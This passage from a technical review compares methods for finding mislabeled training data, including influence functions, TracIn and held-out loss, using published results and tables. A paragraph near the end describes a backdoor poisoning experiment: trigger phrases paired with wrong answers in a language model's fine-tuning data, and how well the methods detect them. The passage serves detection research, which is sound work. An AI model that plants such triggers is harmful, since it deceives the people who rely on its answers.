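Accuracy after retraining is also an indirect measure of how many errors a method found, because removing a correctly labeled but confusing image might raise accuracy, and removing a harmless wrong label might not change it. Yang and colleagues did not try removing either the images with the highest loss or a random 5% of the images.

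Self-LiSSA took about a hundred times as long as Self-TracIn on CIFAR-10N (leaving out the time to compute the gradients) and did slightly worse on four of the five datasets. With two other network designs, each method did better once. The Hessian lets self-influence account for leverage, but it brought no consistent benefit here. Since the squared gradient norm is so close to loss, ranking examples by loss might have achieved much of the same improvement.

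### Language models and held-out loss

Two papers on faster influence estimates for language models also report searches for mislabeled data, but both use validation influence. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) inverts a simple matrix for each training example and averages the results, instead of inverting one large matrix. Its listed baselines are other influence estimators. *HyperINF* (Zhou, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) starts from a rough guess at the inverse and improves it by repeated matrix multiplication. In the paper's simulations with random matrices, HyperINF reached a low error, while DataInf did not and LiSSA did so only in limited circumstances.

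Held-out loss can be computed without a Hessian or trusted labels. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) fine-tuned a language model on one part of a dataset and ranked the examples in another part by loss (*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*). They compared this with confident learning, which adjusts a model's predicted probabilities using estimates of how often each class is mistaken for another. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the share of wrong labels for a random one. Its held-out loss results use the averaged predictions of three fine-tuned models.

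| Dataset | Share of labels wrong | Confident learning, small model | Held-out loss, language models | Confident learning, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, parts of speech | 5% | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Sentence pairs, logical relation | 5% | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Tweets, crowd's majority errors | 20% | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Held-out loss easily beat confident learning, but mainly because it was computed with a better model. With the same language models, confident learning added almost nothing. Chong and colleagues also found that language models with lower loss on the task were consistently better at finding errors, so the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the choice of detector. They tested no influence method, and they looked for errors in evaluation data, where held-out loss is available without extra training.

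The wrong labels in the table came from people. In the first two datasets, they were annotators' answers that disagreed with the final label, and in the third they were majority votes from a crowd that disagreed with experts. Random flips had distinctly high losses, but human errors had lower losses that overlapped much more with those of correct labels. Chong and colleagues explain that human errors often follow from the text itself, so a model can learn them. In the third dataset, where many annotators had made the same mistakes, the better model improved the ranking only slightly. Experiments with random flips, including the 2017 one, therefore probably make finding wrong labels look easier than it is.

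### Held-out loss for the 2017 spam filter

Koh and Liang could have computed held-out loss for their 4,147 training emails by cross-validation. They would have split the emails into five parts, trained a model on four, recorded its loss on each email in the fifth, and repeated this until every email had a loss from a model not trained on it. This requires fitting five logistic regressions, which takes little computation.

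Held-out loss can expose a wrong label that a model trained on the email would fit, because the model that scores the email was trained without it. Held-out loss also includes the training loss, which self-influence leaves out, so it would put an ordinary email with a flipped label near the front of the list even if that email had little effect on the model.

Held-out loss has weaknesses too. In the earlier example with a rare but correct point, that point's held-out loss is 4.2 and the flipped point's is 0.97, so an inspector would still check the correct point first. Held-out loss can also miss repeated errors. In the earlier example with two copies of the flipped point $(5,-1)$, each copy has a held-out loss of 0.34, compared with 0.64 for each ordinary point, so held-out loss ranks the wrong labels last, although self-influence still ranks them first. Putting both copies in the same part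 of the cross-validation split would fix this, but the inspector would have to know that they belong together.

### Early loss

Another option is to measure loss before the model fits the wrong labels. Deng, Chai and colleagues (2024) explain in *MisDetect* why this can work. Each update follows the average gradient, which correctly labeled examples dominate because they are more numerous and more consistent with one another. Their loss therefore falls first, and the loss on mislabeled examples stays high for a while.

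MisDetect trains for three passes through the data and picks out the examples with unusually high or low losses. It then trains a model on the low-loss group and estimates how far adding each high-loss example would move that model's parameters. It removes the examples with the largest effects as mislabeled and repeats the process until the pattern of losses suggests that the network has begun to fit wrong labels. A separate classifier then classifies the remaining cases as mislabeled or correctly labeled.

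On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped at random, MisDetect reached an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for confident learning and 0.62 for a single round of early loss. A single round is unreliable partly because many correctly labeled examples also have high losses at that stage. On a census dataset, the influence check improved on repeated early loss by about 3%, and the final classifier added a further 7.6%. Deng and colleagues compared MisDetect with loss but not with a plain ranking by self-influence.

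They tested which model the influence estimate should come from. On three datasets, estimating the effect of adding an example to the low-loss group gave a higher F1 score than the usual method of estimating the effect of deleting it from the full noisy training set. Their explanation, that a model is more sensitive to an example it has never seen, also applies to held-out loss.

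## How accurate are influence estimates, and does finding wrong labels require accuracy?

The influence formula is a substitute for leave-one-out retraining, so retraining is the natural way to check it. Koh and Liang did this for logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits. They picked a test image that the model got wrong. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, they retrained the model without that image. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual ones. LiSSA's approximation was also accurate, and even a single noisy run picked out the most influential images.

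Koh and Liang also tested a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, which broke the formula's assumptions. It was still improving after 500,000 training steps, and its Hessian needed damping. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The test was fairly gentle because the network had only 2,616 parameters and they "retrained" it by continuing from the existing weights without the image, rather than starting again. The estimates were less accurate at first for a support vector machine, because its loss has a sharp corner where the second derivative doesn't exist. Smoothing the corner for the influence calculation raised the correlation to 0.95.

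All of these comparisons measured influence on a test image, so none directly checked the self-influence scores that Koh and Liang used on the spam emails.

### Removing many points at once

Wrong labels often come in groups, for example when one careless annotator labels hundreds of examples. Removing a large group changes the model much more than removing one point, so a formula that assumes small changes should estimate the effect poorly.

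Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested influence estimates for groups of training points, using logistic regression on five datasets, including the Enron spam emails. For each dataset, they retrained the model without each of 1,700 groups, which contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. The estimates were often much too small, but they ranked the groups in nearly the right order. The Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects, which equals 1 when the two rankings are identical, was between 0.89 and 0.99. These results include the effect on the removed points' own loss, which is the group version of self-influence.

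The earlier example with two copies of a flipped point shows how large the error can be. The formula predicts that removing both copies would raise their combined loss by 0.37, but the true rise is 35.8. For two identical ordinary points, the prediction is 0.09 and the true rise is 0.10, so the formula still ranks the flipped pair above the ordinary pair. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where the estimates and the true effects are not closely related, so the high correlations depend on some property of real datasets that the theory doesn't guarantee.

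This result is little help to an inspector who scores emails one at a time. A group's self-influence includes its members' effects on each other, so it is not just the sum of their individual scores. A group score could expose similar emails that share a wrong label, but only if the inspector already knew which emails to group.

A high influence score for a group of examples is not a sign of bad labels either. Koh and colleagues studied a dataset about chemicals and diseases that automatic rules had labeled. They found that a rule's influence rose with the number of examples it labeled but was unrelated to its accuracy.

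### The dispute over deep networks

The small network tested in 2017 turned out to be a favorable case. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining for networks of increasing size. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, where they could compute the exact Hessian. The Spearman correlation between estimates and retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network's single hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

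The table gives their Spearman correlations for larger datasets, with networks ordered roughly from small to large. Each correlation uses the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images estimated to influence it most.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
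| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the influence estimates become steadily less accurate as the networks get deeper. Without it, the pattern is less regular, and the estimates for two of the CIFAR-10 networks were more accurate than with it. Each figure also comes from only one test image, which is weak evidence because Basu and colleagues found that correlations for the small network ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

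On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. But retraining was itself unreliable at this scale. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for longer on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argue that the validation procedure may be the problem. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found that network width and depth had no significant effect on the accuracy of influence estimates, which suggests that chance may explain the earlier trend on that dataset. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that the estimates were much less accurate in larger networks, as Basu and colleagues had.

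They have two objections to the usual check. First, continuing training from the trained weights may not be a fair substitute for retraining. On MNIST, the test loss fluctuated during this extra training, as if the network had left the minimum it had settled in. Second, Spearman correlation can be high even when the sizes of the predicted changes are badly wrong. Those errors matter for estimating how much a prediction would change, but much less for finding wrong labels, which requires only the ranking.

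### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offer a different explanation: in a neural network, the formula accurately estimates something other than leave-one-out retraining. They split the mismatch into five parts:

- **Starting point:** retraining normally starts from random weights, but the formula only considers solutions near the trained ones.
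- **Damping:** the constant added to the Hessian holds the new weights close to the old ones.
- **Unfinished training:** if training stopped early, more training changes the network even when no point is missing.
- **Linearization:** the formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
- **Solver error:** LiSSA only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

Linearization and solver error are the only mistakes in the calculation itself, and they were small in most networks. For a 20-layer network on MNIST, they shifted the outputs by 0.002 or less on Bae and colleagues' scale, while each of the other parts shifted them by more than 4.

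The quantity that the formula does track is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, start from the trained weights $\hat\theta$ and look for new weights that raise the loss on the point $z$ without changing much else. In symbols, the new weights minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\hat\theta)-\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2.$$

Here $D_i$ measures how far the prediction for training point $i$ has moved from the trained network's prediction, and the last term penalizes changes to the weights. For the usual classification loss, minimizing the first term is equivalent to training the network on its own predictions instead of the labels, so more training has no effect unless a point is removed.

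Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with the PBRF and with retraining from scratch, using five networks on a tenth of MNIST. The Spearman correlations were between 0.52 and 0.99 for the PBRF but between −0.08 and 0.12 for retraining, so the estimates barely predicted how retraining would change the loss on a test image.

They then gave random labels to 10% of the images, trained a network with two hidden layers, and ranked the images by self-influence computed from the PBRF. The top 20% of the ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, and ordinary influence functions did about as well. For the same type of network, estimates of influence on test images had a Spearman correlation of only 0.01 with the results of retraining from scratch. Self-influence is a different measure, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a score can find wrong labels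 without predicting the effect of retraining. The only baseline for finding wrong labels was random order, so the test doesn't show whether ranking by training loss would have done as well.

The PBRF also has a weakness when a network has memorized wrong labels. The term $D_i$ for the removed point partly cancels its loss term, leaving a push proportional to the network's current error on that point, which is almost zero for a memorized label. A network trained from scratch without that point might give the label almost no probability. An estimate can therefore match the PBRF well and still give memorized wrong labels very low scores.

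### Stability across training runs

An influence score that changes with each new random seed reflects the training run more than the data. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small networks on 1,000 MNIST images of 0s and 1s. They computed the influence of every training image on each of 200 test images, then changed one detail of training, retrained, and computed the influences again. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between runs.

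| What changed between runs | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence functions | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Order of the training data | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Batch size | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

Leave-one-out retraining was almost as unstable as influence functions, although researchers often treat its results as the correct answer. The task was very easy, so removing one of 1,000 training images probably had little effect on the model's prediction for any test image, and chance differences between runs could easily be larger than that effect. Influence estimates can't consistently match retraining results that change from run to run.

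The most stable methods K and Søgaard tested were also the worst at finding examples that an attacker had corrupted, so a stable score is not necessarily a useful one. Averaging scores over several states of the model helped, and averaged TracIn did best.

Self-influence seems to be much more consistent across training runs than influence on test examples. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) found that self-influence rankings from different seeds correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 on one dataset. This is partly because of how the scores are calculated. Influence on a test example multiplies two different gradients, so its sign and size depend on the angle between them, which can change from one run to the next. Self-influence uses the same gradient twice, so nothing cancels and the score is never negative. It also depends heavily on the model's error, and different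 networks trained on the same data tend to have high error on the same examples. Self-influence may therefore rank an unusual but correctly labeled example near the top in every run.

*f-INE* (2025) includes the randomness of training in its definition of influence. It defines an example's influence by how easily a statistical test could tell models trained with the example from models trained without it. An example whose apparent effect is no larger than the usual variation between training runs would have little influence.

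### What the score measures

Two influence methods can both be exactly right and still rank the training data differently if they define influence in different ways. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that every influence score depends on three choices: which behavior of the model to measure, how to change the training data, and how the model responds to that change.

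They demonstrated this with logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, where they could compute the effects exactly. They compared rankings using Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When they measured effects on the model's raw score for a class (its logit) instead of its loss, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.41. When they took one training step on a point instead of fully re-optimizing the model with slightly more weight on it, the correlation was 0.04. TracIn adds up the effects of training steps, while influence functions assume re-optimization, so there is little reason to expect their rankings to agree.

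Li and colleagues then looked for wrong labels in CIFAR-10. They trained an 18-layer network on 45,000 images, 20% of them mislabeled, and kept another 5,000 correctly labeled images as a trusted set. They scored each training image by its estimated effect on the trusted images (validation influence), whereas Koh and Liang used self-influence. They measured that effect as the change in the loss, in the correct class's logit, or in the margin between that logit and the highest other one. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 0.20 for a random order.

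| Method | Trusted loss | Correct class's logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product, final model | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| LiSSA | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

LiSSA did better than TracIn when both used the loss on trusted images, but switching to the logit made TracIn much better and LiSSA much worse, which reversed their ranking. TracIn may have improved because a trusted image's loss has almost no gradient once the network classifies it confidently, while its logit still has one, so more of the trusted images contribute to the score.

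The AUPRC covers the whole ranking, but an inspector may only check the top of it. LiSSA with the logit had a mediocre AUPRC, yet 99.5% of its top 450 images were mislabeled. TracIn with the logit did best over the top 4,500, where 83% of its images were mislabeled. Those images made up about two fifths of all the wrong labels.

Removing those 4,500 images and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.1 when TracIn used trusted loss. These figures are noisy, though. For example, removing LiSSA's top 450 images, almost all mislabeled, appeared to lower accuracy by 1.6 points.

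The results for other networks fit the earlier point about memorized labels. Li and colleagues trained three other designs for 100 passes through the data instead of 40. LiSSA's best AUPRC fell to 0.42, 0.31 and 0.24, while TracIn with the logit scored between 0.65 and 0.80. LiSSA uses only the final model, which had more time to fit the wrong labels, while TracIn also uses earlier checkpoints. This is only a likely explanation, because the networks differed in design as well as training time. None of these experiments included a ranking by training loss.

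Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which paired a trigger phrase in a particular context with a wrong answer. One of their baselines ranked examples by gradient norm, which gives the same order as self-influence computed without the Hessian. Its AUPRC was 0.115, barely above the 0.105 for random order. The wrong answers all followed the same rule, so the model could learn them like any other pattern.

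TracIn reached 0.872 when it measured the model's score for the wrong answer on prompts containing the trigger. Removing the 500 examples it ranked highest cut the attack's success rate from 81% to 5%. But an inspector would already have to know about the attack to choose those prompts. No gradient-based method, including TracIn, scored above 0.31 when the measurement left out the trigger or the wrong answer.

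### Ranking well without estimating accurately

Finding wrong labels is easier than predicting the effect of removing them. A detection curve depends only on whether wrong labels rank above correct ones, not on the size of the scores or the order within each group. For instance, the flipped point in the earlier example still had the highest self-influence, even though the estimate was far too small.

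Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and exact retraining would rank all 100 above the rest. An estimate that also ranks those 100 above the other 900, but orders each group randomly, would find the wrong labels as fast as any ranking could. Its expected Kendall correlation with the exact ranking would be only 0.18, because 82% of the pairs contain two wrong labels or two correct ones, and the estimate orders those pairs randomly. A check against retraining could therefore make this estimate look poor.

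Accurate influence estimates don't guarantee good detection either. In the earlier example, even exact retraining ranked the rare but correctly labeled point above the one with the flipped label.

Accuracy matters more for finding wrong labels faster than training loss does than for finding them in the first place. Any advantage over loss must come mainly from leverage, which depends on the inverse Hessian. The influence formula estimates leverage well in logistic regression. If the estimate is poor in a deep network, self-influence could still find many wrong labels because of its error factor, but no faster than loss would.

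Success at finding wrong labels is weak evidence that influence estimates can explain individual predictions. Bae and colleagues note that researchers often evaluate influence methods by how well they recover mislabeled examples, because the estimates match retraining so poorly in neural networks. But explaining why a model misclassified a particular email requires knowing which training emails affected the prediction and whether each one made the mistake more or less likely. A method could find most of the wrong labels in a dataset and still be wrong about those effects.
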